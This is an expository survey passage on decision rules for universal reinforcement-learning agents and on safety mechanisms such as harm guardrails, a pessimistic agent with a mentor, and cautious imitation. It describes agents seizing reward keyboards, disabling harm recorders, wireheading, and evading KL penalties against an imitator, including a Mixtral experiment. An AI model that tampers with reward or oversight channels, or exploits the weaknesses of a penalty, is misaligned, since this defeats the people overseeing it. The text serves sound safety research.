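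Static MDL can also have an infinite log loss. Suppose a fair coin is the true source and has weight 0.7, while "always 0" has weight 0.3. If the first two tosses are zeros, which happens with probability 1/4, "always 0" has the higher posterior weight, and static MDL assigns probability 0 to a 1 on the next toss. It continues to do so until a 1 eventually comes, which makes the total log loss infinite. After the same two zeros, the mixture would assign a 1 on the third toss a probability of 0.18.

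The leading hypothesis also may never stop changing. Poland and Hutter construct two hypotheses whose weight ratio converges but keeps crossing its limit, so for suitable prior weights the two alternate in the lead forever. This does not harm static or dynamic MDL, because the two hypotheses' forecasts approach each other. With probability 1, the leader eventually stops changing if the bits are independent under every hypothesis and each of the true probabilities is either 0 or above some fixed positive number.

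### One decision

A single decision illustrates the difference between the rules. Suppose three hypotheses have posterior weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. For each hypothesis, one action gives a reward of 1 if that hypothesis is true and 0 otherwise. A fourth action, the hedge, gives a reward of 0.6 whichever hypothesis is true.

| Rule | Choice | Reward if the first, second or third hypothesis is true | Expected reward |
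|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the mixture | The hedge | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Highest posterior weight | The first action | 1, 0, 0 | 0.4 |
| Draw from the posterior | One of the first three actions | 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.345 |
| Optimism | One of the first three actions (a three-way tie) | 1 in one case, 0 in the others | 0.4 at most |

An agent that draws one hypothesis from the posterior and acts on it has an expected reward of 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345, because it gets a reward only if it draws the true hypothesis. Only an agent that averages over the hypotheses ever chooses the hedge, because under each single hypothesis some other action does better, with a reward of 1.

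The complete class theorem, a classical result in statistics, supports averaging without assuming that these particular weights are right. A decision rule is admissible, or Pareto optimal over the hypotheses, if no other rule does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one. By the theorem, under suitable conditions, every admissible rule maximises expected reward for some prior weights or is a limit of rules that do. With finitely many hypotheses, the reason is geometric. Each rule corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its rewards under the various hypotheses. Randomising between rules fills in the space between their points, so the points form a convex set. An admissible rule's point lies on the upper edge of this set, where a plane can touch the set without cutting through it, and the slopes of that plane give the prior weights.

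Drawing from the posterior is not admissible in this example, because the hedge has a higher expected reward whichever hypothesis is true. Drawing is therefore not optimal under any prior. The first action is admissible, because an agent that gave the first hypothesis a weight above 0.6 would choose it. The theorem requires only that the choice be optimal under some prior, which need not be the agent's own.

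But a general policy of following the leading hypothesis can fail the test too. Suppose the three hypotheses start with equal weights, and the agent receives a clue that names the true hypothesis with probability 0.4 and the other two with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. If these probabilities rotate from one hypothesis to the next, the weights after any clue are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in some order, with the named hypothesis in the lead. An agent that bets on the leader then earns 0.4 on average whichever hypothesis is true, while an agent that always hedges earns 0.6.

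The theorem gives little help in the class of all computable environments, where, as the last section explained, every policy is Pareto optimal.

### When the decision repeats

Suppose the agent faces the same choice at every step, with a discount of 0.9, and the same hypothesis stays true throughout. An agent that averages over the hypotheses now no longer hedges. It tries the first action, then the second if that fails, and then the third, and this strategy has a value of 0.918. An agent that follows the leading hypothesis does the same. An agent that draws a hypothesis afresh at each step has a value of 0.906. The difference almost disappears because a wrong guess loses one reward and permanently rules out a hypothesis.

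An agent that averages over the whole mixture may still explore too little. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example that can be pictured as a locked door. At every step, the agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or try the door, which gives a reward of 0 while locked and 1 once it has opened. The hypothesis that the door never opens has prior weight 1/2. The hypothesis that it opens at step i has prior weight 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)), which is 1/4 for the first step, i = 0.

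Trying the door once at the start, and playing safe if it is locked, has a value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is better than never trying. But if the agent tries again at step 100 and finds the door locked, the weight of "never opens" rises to 102/103. From then on, another attempt has a value of at most 0.456, so the agent never tries again. If the door opens at step 200, the agent earns half of what it could from that step on.

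The other three rules behave quite differently:

- "Never opens" is in the lead from the beginning, so an agent that follows the leading hypothesis never tries the door at all.
- There is always a hypothesis under which the door opens at this very step, so an optimist tries it every time. If the door never opens, the optimist earns nothing, ever.
- After a failure at step 100, an agent that draws from the posterior has about a 1 percent chance on each draw of picking a hypothesis under which the door opens later. It therefore keeps trying, but more and more rarely.

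An agent that acts on the leading hypothesis still learns the value of its own policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the value MDL assigns to this policy converges to the true value, as the mixture's value does. In the version described in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), the agent acts on the simplest environment consistent with the data until new data refute it. Such an agent needs a separate reason to explore if it is to learn about other policies. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), by Lattimore and Hutter, adds bursts of exploration and shows that the agent's average shortfall from the optimal value then tends to 0 in every deterministic computable environment.

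### Thompson sampling

Drawing a hypothesis from the posterior and acting on it goes back to a 1933 proposal by Thompson for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, apply it to any countable class of environments. The agent repeats three steps:

1. Draw an environment ν with probability equal to its posterior weight.
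2. Follow an optimal policy for ν until only a small fraction ε of the remaining discount weight is left.
3. Update the weights on everything observed, and draw again.

The fraction ε shrinks towards 0 over time. With a discount of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent acts on each hypothesis it draws for 44 steps. This gives it time to finish plans that give reward only at the end.

Let V*(μ | h) be the highest value that any policy can still achieve in μ after the history h, and let π_T be the sampling policy. Leike and colleagues prove that for every environment μ in the class

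E[V*(μ | h) − V(π_T, μ | h)] → 0

as h grows. They call this asymptotic optimality in mean. It is equivalent to saying that, for any fixed amount, the probability of a shortfall larger than that amount tends to 0.

The proof starts from the fact that the posterior weights converge and that μ's weight stays above some positive number. Almost all the weight ends up on finitely many hypotheses, and these come to agree with μ about the results of the agent's own policy. But the agent's policy includes a fixed chance of drawing any one of these hypotheses, twice in a row if one period is too short. They must therefore also agree with μ about the results of each other's optimal policies. Let ν be the environment that the agent has drawn, and let π_μ and π_ν be the optimal policies for μ and ν. After a long history,

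V(π_μ, μ) ≈ V(π_μ, ν) ≤ V(π_ν, ν) ≈ V(π_ν, μ).

The two approximate equalities hold because the hypotheses agree, and the inequality holds because π_ν is optimal in ν. The agent follows π_ν, so it does almost as well as if it knew μ.

This theorem requires only that the prior weights be positive, so a dogmatic prior cannot control the agent's behavior forever. In the last section's example, the environment that threatens hell had 99 percent of the weight. A sampling agent draws a different environment about once in a hundred draws, and if that leads it to deviate and no hell follows, the threat is refuted. But this may take an extremely long time. If the only hypothesis that recommends the right action has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the agent needs about 10³⁰ draws on average to pick it. Leike and colleagues give no rate of convergence and think none is likely to exist for such large classes.

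The agent need not be strongly asymptotically optimal, which would require the shortfall to tend to 0 with probability 1. Leike and colleagues describe an environment in which the agent can always earn 0.5, or can take two steps without reward towards a prize that may have become available. If the prize never becomes available, the agent still takes the first step whenever it has drawn a hypothesis that predicts the prize. With a discount of 0.9, the best value from there is 0.45, for turning back at once, but the agent is committed to going on, which is worth at most 0.405. The shortfall is therefore at least 0.045 infinitely often, though ever more rarely.

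Cohen and colleagues say that Thompson sampling has weak asymptotic optimality. This is the weaker standard from the last section, which requires only that the average shortfall tend to 0 with probability 1. The 2016 paper does not prove that Thompson sampling meets it. The paper explains that convergence in mean neither implies weak asymptotic optimality nor follows from it, and leaves the question open for Thompson sampling.

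### Regret and recovery

All these standards compare the agent with the best it can still do from its present position. Regret is more demanding because it compares the agent's total expected reward over the first m steps with the most any policy could have earned from the start. If regret is sublinear, the average loss per step tends to 0. No agent can guarantee sublinear regret in every environment, because an early mistake may be permanent.

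Leike and colleagues therefore assume that the environment is recoverable. Their definition compares an agent that has acted optimally up to step t with one that has followed the worst possible policy, when both act optimally from then on. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values tends to 0 as t grows. Under this assumption, every policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean, including Thompson sampling, has sublinear regret, provided that the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the agent's horizon grows more slowly than t.

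The assumption is very strong for a constant discount. An agent with a discount of 0.9 gives little weight to rewards more than 44 steps ahead, so the environment has to allow faster and faster recovery as time passes. Leike and colleagues suggest the weights e^(−√t)/√t instead. With these, 99 percent of the remaining weight falls within the next 940 steps or so at step 10,000, and within about 9,200 steps at step one million. An environment with finitely many states is then recoverable if the agent can get from any state to any other, even if it cannot observe the state directly.

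Early on, sampling can lose much more reward than averaging. Suppose there are 1,001 levers and 1,000 equally likely hypotheses. The first lever always gives a reward of 0.99. Under each hypothesis, a different one of the remaining levers gives 1 and the others give nothing. An agent that averages, with a discount of 0.9, pulls the first lever forever and loses 10 over 1,000 steps compared with always pulling the best lever. A sampling agent tries about 500 levers on average before it finds the best one, and it loses at least 1 on each failed trial. After that it gains only 0.01 per step over the averaging agent, so it needs about 50,000 steps to make up for losing 500.

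If the mixture ξ is itself a hypothesis in the class, as it is for AIXI, one can give it a prior weight close to 1. Its posterior weight never changes, so a Thompson sampler draws ξ nearly every time and behaves like AIXI on those draws. Leike and colleagues point out that this can bring the sampler's expected reward under the mixture arbitrarily close to AIXI's.

### Optimism

An optimistic agent explores because it acts on the most favorable hypothesis it has not ruled out. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, study this rule for a finite class of deterministic environments. Their agent considers every environment that fits the data and picks the environment and policy with the highest value. The agent follows this policy until the data contradict the environment, then discards that environment and chooses again.

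This agent acts optimally from some step onwards. It can discard only finitely many environments, so it eventually makes its last choice. It then receives the rewards it predicted, and no remaining environment, including the true one, allows more. The agent may never find out which environment it is in, but by then not knowing no longer reduces its reward.

Sunehag and Hutter also bound the number of steps at which the agent falls short by more than a given amount. With a discount of 0.9, the agent falls short by more than 0.01 on at most about 46 steps for each environment in the class, or 46,000 for a class of a thousand. Like MDL's error bound, this bound grows linearly with the number of hypotheses, not logarithmically.

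Chance makes it harder to rule out an environment, so the agent keeps every environment that gives the observed percepts at least a fraction z of the highest probability that any environment gives them. With probability at least 1 − z(|M| − 1), where |M| is the number of environments, the agent's shortfall eventually stays below any fixed amount. For a thousand environments and z = 0.00001, that probability is at least 99 percent. However, a smaller z makes the agent hold on to attractive but false hypotheses for longer.

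The locked door example shows why these guarantees do not extend to every infinite class, since the optimist there always has another hopeful hypothesis to try. A short list of hypotheses may be more realistic anyway. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) considers agents that can maintain only a limited number of hypotheses and plan less far ahead than their designer would like.

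### Exploring to learn

Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility theorem from the last section rules out strong asymptotic optimality only for agents that don't randomise. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t can avoid this limitation. It explores infinitely often because these probabilities add up to infinity, but at late steps the chance of exploring is too small to affect the value much.

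Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, use this idea to build an agent called Inq. Its shortfall tends to 0 with probability 1 in every computable environment, provided its horizon does not keep growing. A constant discount meets this condition.

Inq usually does what is best under the mixture. For every length m, it also considers the m-step plan from which it expects to learn most, measuring the gain by the relative entropy between its posterior weights after and before the plan. It takes the next action of such a plan with a probability proportional to the expected gain, up to a maximum of 1/(m²(m + 1)). At any step, up to m plans of length m could be under way, with different starting points, so the maximum probabilities for all lengths add up to 1. Cohen and colleagues choose prior weights with finite entropy, which limits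 how much there is to learn in total. The expected gains and the probability of exploring therefore tend to 0. By then the mixture is accurate about every plan, including those that Inq does not normally follow.

Exploring at random with probability 1/t at step t would not be enough, because the agent could miss rare opportunities. Suppose an opportunity arises only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The chance that the agent explores at any of these steps from 1,024 onwards is less than 1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + …, or about 0.2 percent. Inq avoids this problem because it is more likely to explore when there is more to learn. Thompson sampling explores less widely than Inq, because it tests only plans that are optimal under a hypothesis it has drawn.

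None of these agents is a practical program for the universal class. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* proves that no computable agent can be asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, even in the weak sense.

### Curiosity and traps

To become optimal in every computable environment, an agent must test every possibility, including fatal ones. Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove this under the No Heaven assumption, which is that no behaviour in the true environment has a value approaching the maximum of 1.

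The first result is that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, carry out any computable plan of a fixed length infinitely often from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The proof extends the last section's argument about the risky action. If the agent carried out the plan only n times, it would fail in an environment that is identical to the true one until the plan is carried out for the (n + 1)th time and gives the maximum reward forever afterwards. It would fail there because it would keep coming within one action of that reward without ever getting it.

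Suppose that in some recurring situation a certain plan has at least a 0.1 percent chance of destroying the agent. The agent carries out the plan again and again, and its chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is below 0.005 percent. Unless such situations stop recurring, it is eventually destroyed with probability 1. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer reach its own destruction, because in the real world that would mean a great loss of ability. They prove a similar theorem for weak asymptotic optimality, where the dangerous situation must recur in a positive fraction of all steps.

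They add that Thompson sampling and Inq try everything in this sense even without the No Heaven assumption. Leike and colleagues had already warned that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap in case it contains hidden treasure.

A coauthor of Cohen and colleagues' 2020 paper recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question without jumping. An agent that is guaranteed to become optimal would have to jump. Cohen and colleagues therefore think it reasonable that AIXI may eventually stop exploring.

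They propose an agent named Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee hands over control with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, and otherwise maximises expected reward. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and hardly ever asks for help. Relying on the mentor protects Mentee only to the extent that the mentor avoids disasters, and they give up the claim that the agent is optimal in every environment.

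### Why no rule wins on every criterion

The four rules have different aims. Averaging maximises expected reward under the agent's own weights. MDL minimises a description length that has no term for reward, but it lets the agent plan with only one hypothesis. Thompson sampling chooses each policy with the probability that it is the best one, which maximises nothing in a single decision but ensures that the agent tries every serious possibility. Optimism aims for the highest reward that the data still allow.

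These aims conflict, as in the last section's example of an irreversible choice between a safe and a risky action, with a weight of 0.4 on the good environment.

| Rule | Eventual reward per step, good environment | Eventual reward per step, bad environment | Weighted average | Optimal in the limit in both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Highest posterior weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
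| Thompson sampling | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Optimism | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | Yes |

The optimist takes the risk at once. The sampling agent takes it as soon as it draws the good environment, and the chance that it is still playing safe after ten draws is 0.6 percent. No rule could avoid the conflict, because only taking the risk reveals which environment is true. To become optimal in the good environment, an agent must take the risk with probability 1, and it will then do the same in the bad one.

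## How should an agent act when the surviving hypotheses disagree about a new action?

An agent that has to avoid harm should judge an untried action by whichever hypothesis predicts the most harm among those that still have substantial weight, which is safer than relying on the mixture's average forecast. This rule has a guarantee if the true hypothesis has positive prior weight, but it also blocks many harmless actions.

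Hypotheses that have agreed on all the data so far keep their relative weights, but they may disagree completely about an untried action, and perhaps only trying it would tell them apart. Suppose three hypotheses remain, and each gives a probability that some new action causes harm:

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
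| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 |

The products add up to 5.9 percent, the mixture's probability of harm. An agent that accepts risks below 10 percent would go ahead, although the risk is 50 percent if C is true. Bengio and colleagues compare the hypotheses to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which one. A vote may go against that member, so they consider the committee's highest estimate of harm, which is at least as high as the correct one. But the universal class always has hypotheses that predict disaster, so an agent that uses the highest estimate needs a rule for which ones to ignore.

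### Bounds on the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail, a check that estimates the risk of each proposed action and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit. For i.i.d. data, they pick the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm, and use its prediction as the risk estimate. In the table, that hypothesis is C, so the guardrail estimates the risk at 50 percent and blocks the action.

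The proof is short. With i.i.d. data and distinct hypotheses, the true hypothesis μ has the largest posterior weight from some step onwards. Let ν be the hypothesis that the guardrail picks, and let h(ν) be the probability of harm under ν. From that step on,

w(μ | x) h(ν) ≥ w(ν | x) h(ν) ≥ w(μ | x) h(μ).

The first inequality holds because μ has the largest weight, and the second because ν has the largest product. Dividing by w(μ | x) gives h(ν) ≥ h(μ), so the guardrail no longer underestimates the risk.

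This result has limited use. Nobody can tell when that step has been reached, and by the time μ has nearly all the weight, the plain average is almost right too. The proof also assumes that no two hypotheses give the same distribution over the data, so it does not cover the hard case, where hypotheses differ only about something the data never show.

For other kinds of data, μ may never have the largest posterior weight. Bengio and colleagues instead use the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior weight never falls below δ w(μ). Their first bound divides the largest product by δ w(μ). If w(μ) is 1/1,024 and δ is 0.05, this multiplies the product by 20,480. C's product of 0.05 then gives an upper bound of 1,024 on the probability of harm, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

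A second bound works better. The hypotheses are ranked by posterior weight, and a hypothesis belongs to the high-weight set if its weight is at least a small fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm that any hypothesis in the set assigns.

The combined weight is never more than 1, so every hypothesis with a weight of at least α is in the set. If α is below δ w(μ), μ therefore stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as μ is in the set, the highest estimate in the set is at least the true risk. If μ has a prior weight of 1/1,024 and the failure probability δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

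The set is always finite, because each further member raises the combined weight by a factor of at least 1/(1 − α). If the leading hypothesis has a weight of 0.1, a set with this α has at most about 47,000 members. For a true hypothesis of 100 bits, α would have to be below 4 × 10⁻³², and the set could be extremely large.

The two guardrails can give different results. If the weights in the table were 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01, A would have the largest product, and the first guardrail would estimate the risk at 1 percent. The second would still block the action for any α up to 0.01.

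### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features, each 0 or 1, which the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features set to 1. Every reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with equal weight on each of the 1,024 possible lists.

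The machine explodes and ends the episode if a reward exceeds the best arm's expected reward. The arms with the highest expected rewards are therefore also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and also ends if the guardrail blocks every arm. Each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes at several risk limits.

| Guardrail | Estimate of the risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True hypothesis | The actual risk | Almost no deaths at low limits, many at a limit of 10 percent |
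| Average | The mixture's forecast | No deaths at low limits, frequent deaths and generally less reward than the first guardrail at higher ones |
| Largest product | The forecast of the hypothesis with the largest product | Very cautious |
| High-weight set | The highest forecast in the set | Depends strongly on α |

Even the guardrail that uses the true hypothesis fails at a limit of 10 percent, because 25 steps at that risk give a 93 percent chance of an explosion. An α near 1 leaves few hypotheses in the high-weight set, so the guardrail rarely blocks anything and the agent often dies. The extra risk increases reward up to a point, but at the 10 percent limit early deaths begin to reduce it. With α near 0, the guardrail blocks almost every arm, and both deaths and reward are low. At intermediate values, its results are closer to those of plain averaging, sometimes worse on both reward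 and deaths and sometimes better on both.

In a separate run without blocking or explosions, Bengio and colleagues compared the estimates with the true risks. For arms with a true risk of 50 percent, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk when α was large. It still overestimated the risk more often than the theory requires, but mainly for the less dangerous arms. The theory provides no guarantee here unless α is below 1/1,024, and with small values of α the guardrail blocks almost everything.

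The experiment is also a favourable test for averaging because it draws the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent uses as its prior. Over many episodes, the mixture's forecasts of harm are therefore right on average. Caution should matter more when the prior gives the truth too little weight, but the experiment doesn't test that case.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

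A guardrail needs a definition of harm because its hypotheses must predict harm. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that needs only rewards. The agent collects environments in descending order of posterior weight until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then follows the policy whose lowest value across these environments is highest.

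With β = 0.95, such an agent takes the irreversible risk from the earlier example only if the good environment has weight above 0.95. It also refuses the reversible trial, because a failed trial is worth 0.45 and playing safe is worth 0.5. On its own, it would learn very little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor who can act in its place.

At each step, the agent draws an environment and a model of the mentor from its posterior, as in Thompson sampling, and uses them to calculate the value of following the mentor. It hands control to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's, and that the probability of handing over control tends to 0. They assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy both have positive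 prior weight, and that the true rewards stay above some positive number.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, and let μ_E be an environment that is identical to the true one until E happens and pays 0 forever afterwards. This is the hell of the dogmatic priors again, now put to good use. Until E happens, μ_E and μ make the same predictions, so μ_E's weight remains a fixed fraction c of μ's. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E always stays among the environments that the agent considers. Any policy that causes E at once then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent picks something else or calls the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

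(1 − β) / (c w(μ)).

E only has to be simple enough to compute that the class contains μ_E. The designers do not have to describe E or even think of it. But the agent has to be extremely pessimistic. If w(μ) is 1/1,024 and μ_E takes ten more bits to describe than μ, a failure probability of 5 percent requires 1 − β to be about 5 × 10⁻⁸. Cohen and Hutter reply that letting the mentor act alone at first could, in practice, greatly raise the weight of μ.

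The guarantee covers only the last step towards an event. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever β is. An observer checking for bias will therefore eventually become 99 percent certain of it, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. The agent can avoid the choice that brings the observer to 99 percent, but its earlier choices can bring the observer close, and the mentor's next toss may then be enough. A mentor who is meant to prevent catastrophes must therefore also act safely in situations the agent has created.

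### When harm and its record come apart

Data cannot settle some disagreements, even after the agent has tried the action. Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses about what the harm signal means: it is 1 when harm has occurred, or it is 1 when someone or something has recorded harm. As long as harm is recorded correctly, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so the data don't change the ratio of their weights from what it was in the prior.

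If the recording ever fails, the data favour the wrong hypothesis. Suppose someone has disabled the recorder. The first hypothesis assigns a 99 percent probability to harm, and so only 1 percent to a signal of 0, while the second assigns 100 percent to a signal of 0. The signal is 0, and the first hypothesis's weight falls by a factor of 100 relative to the second's. An agent that learned from such data would come to regard disabling the recorder as a way to prevent harm.

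The high-weight set offers some protection. With a small enough α, it very probably contains both hypotheses as long as the recording has not failed. If tampering with the recorder is a harm under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can block the first attempt. The protection is weaker after a successful attempt, because the data are then evidence against the first hypothesis.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes the parallel argument about reward. People send an agent a large reward to indicate that something in the world has satisfied them, and the agent has to work out what that was. It may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that". The agent then has an incentive to take control of the reward channel, which is often called wireheading.

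Cohen and Hutter (2020) give an example in which an operator in Oxford types the agent's rewards on a keyboard. In one model, the reward is whatever number someone enters there, and in another it is how satisfied the operators are. A Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard once to test which model is right. Since the agent observes only the number that arrives, this experiment would favour the keyboard model. A sufficiently pessimistic agent still considers both models and expects little reward from seizing the keyboard, because the operators would be dissatisfied. Cohen and Hutter call this reasoning informal and do not claim to have settled the matter.

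Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude in The Decoder that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Besides ambiguity about reward, this conclusion requires that the agent be able to reach the reward channel and overcome people who try to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* objects that the assumption about available actions fails for a system that can do only a few simple things, though it adds that internet access could make many complex actions possible. Another objection, discussed in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, is that a trained system may not pursue reward. Training with rewards changes a network's behaviour, but the network need not end up planning to get more of them. This is a serious objection to applying the argument to neural networks,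 but it doesn't apply to AIXI, which maximises expected reward by definition.

### An imitator that asks for help

An agent can avoid predicting harm or reward by imitating someone who acts safely. Its hypotheses are then models of the demonstrator, and these may also disagree in new situations. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses the same kind of high-weight set. The imitator's probability of taking each action is the lowest that any model in the set assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

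Suppose the set contains two models. One gives "left" and "right" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator goes left with probability 0.4, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If all the models agree, it never asks. Only the demonstrator's actions change the models' weights.

As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. It therefore never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. Unlike the earlier formal work on imitation that it reviews, the paper doesn't assume that the environment restarts after each episode, so it also covers cases where a mistake can't be undone, such as a driver wrecking their only car.

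Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the travel agent chooses each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. There are therefore 3¹² possible models, or about half a million. A client leaves if they notice that the recommendations no longer follow the right probabilities. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. Clients request a recommendation at three steps in eight, so the imitator handled about 96 percent of requests alone.

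The proved bound is much weaker. The expected sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help is at most

|𝒜| α⁻³ (24/w(μ) + 12),

where |𝒜| is the number of actions and w(μ) is now the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator. For two actions, a prior weight of 1/1,024 and α = 0.00005, this is about 4 × 10¹⁷. It ensures that requests for help become rare eventually, but it gives no useful estimate of when.

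Cohen and colleagues also prove that an event that is very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator. But with the same values and 1,000 steps, their formula gives no useful bound unless the event's original probability is below about e^(−75,000,000). A cruder argument gives a tighter bound over so few steps. If we count the steps at which the demonstrator steps in, an action's probability can at most double at each step, so over 1,000 steps an event's probability can grow by a factor of at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰. This bound is still far too weak to show that a one-in-a-billion accident stays unlikely. Cohen and colleagues say they don't know whether better rates are possible.

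### Staying close to an imitator

Imitation does not reward an agent for doing better than its demonstrator. A common compromise is to train an agent for reward but penalise it for straying from an imitator. Developers of language models do this when they train a model to predict human text and then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning. The usual penalty is the relative entropy of the agent's policy with respect to the imitator's. If the agent is certain to take an action to which the imitator gives a probability of 1/1,024, the penalty is 10 bits.

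Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this gives little protection if the imitator is a Bayesian mixture. For any model ν of the demonstrator and any event E that has not yet happened, the universal class also contains a model ν′ that behaves like ν until E happens and then acts to get nearly the maximum reward. Describing ν′ takes only a few more bits than describing ν, because the description only has to add E, the reward function and a target level of reward.

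If the extra length is 50 bits, each ν′ starts with at least 2⁻⁵⁰ of the weight of its ν. The two make identical predictions until E happens, so this ratio doesn't change before then. When E happens, at least 2⁻⁵⁰ of the mixture's weight is on hypotheses that predict reward-maximising behaviour from then on. An agent that switches to this behaviour incurs a total penalty of at most 50 bits, or about 35 nats, over the rest of its life, even if the demonstrator would never have behaved that way.

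More training data hardly helps, because the data rule out only the switches that would already have happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Mixtures assign probability to exceptions to "all ravens are black" for a similar reason.

They looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and an unmodified copy of the model played the student. The reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the agent could depart from the original model by at most 10 or 20 nats in total.

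With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5 each time. The agent used most of its nats at the start, since a model that has seen a few empty replies assigns higher probability to more of them. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. A likelihood ratio of 10 nats is about 22,000 to 1, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the training conversations had a teacher who stayed silent like this. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the original model over the 10-nat agents 85 percent of the time and over the 20-nat agents 89 percent of the time.

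The experiment supports part of the theory, that continuing a simple pattern carries little penalty once it has begun. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the best ways to get reward are generally simple. Mixtral also isn't a Bayesian mixture over programs, and silence is a milder failure than the ones they fear.

Their remedy is to measure the penalty against the cautious imitator from the previous paper. As long as the true model is in its set, that imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The penalty for departing from the demonstrator is therefore at least as large as it would be if measured against the demonstrator directly. In some situations the penalty may be too large for every action, and the agent then has to stop and ask for help. Cohen and colleagues could not test this because nobody had a practical way to approximate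 such an imitator.

### What caution costs and where it fails

The construction that makes these agents safe also makes them timid. For every untried action, the universal class contains a copy of the truth altered only to make that action disastrous. If the copy is ten bits longer, its weight stays at about a thousandth of the truth's until someone tries the action, no matter how much other data comes in. If the truth has half the total weight and α = 0.00005, a guardrail takes account of every such copy up to 13 bits longer than the truth.

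Bengio and colleagues call this an open problem and suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless actions. Each demonstration refutes the copies that predicted disaster from that action. Raising α after a long period of safe data would also help. If the true hypothesis has half the weight by then, a failure probability of 5 percent allows an α just under 0.025, and copies six or more bits longer than the truth drop out of the set. But to choose α this way, the designers would have to estimate the weight of the true hypothesis without knowing which one it is.

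Computation is a further obstacle. Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only for very simple classes of environments. The imitator is computable if its models are programs that run in linear time, but it still has to compare a vast number of them. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the posterior and to search for alarming hypotheses. They point out that these estimates will contain errors, which the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit. An ensemble of a few networks could replace the high-weight set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the networks may miss the same hypothesis.

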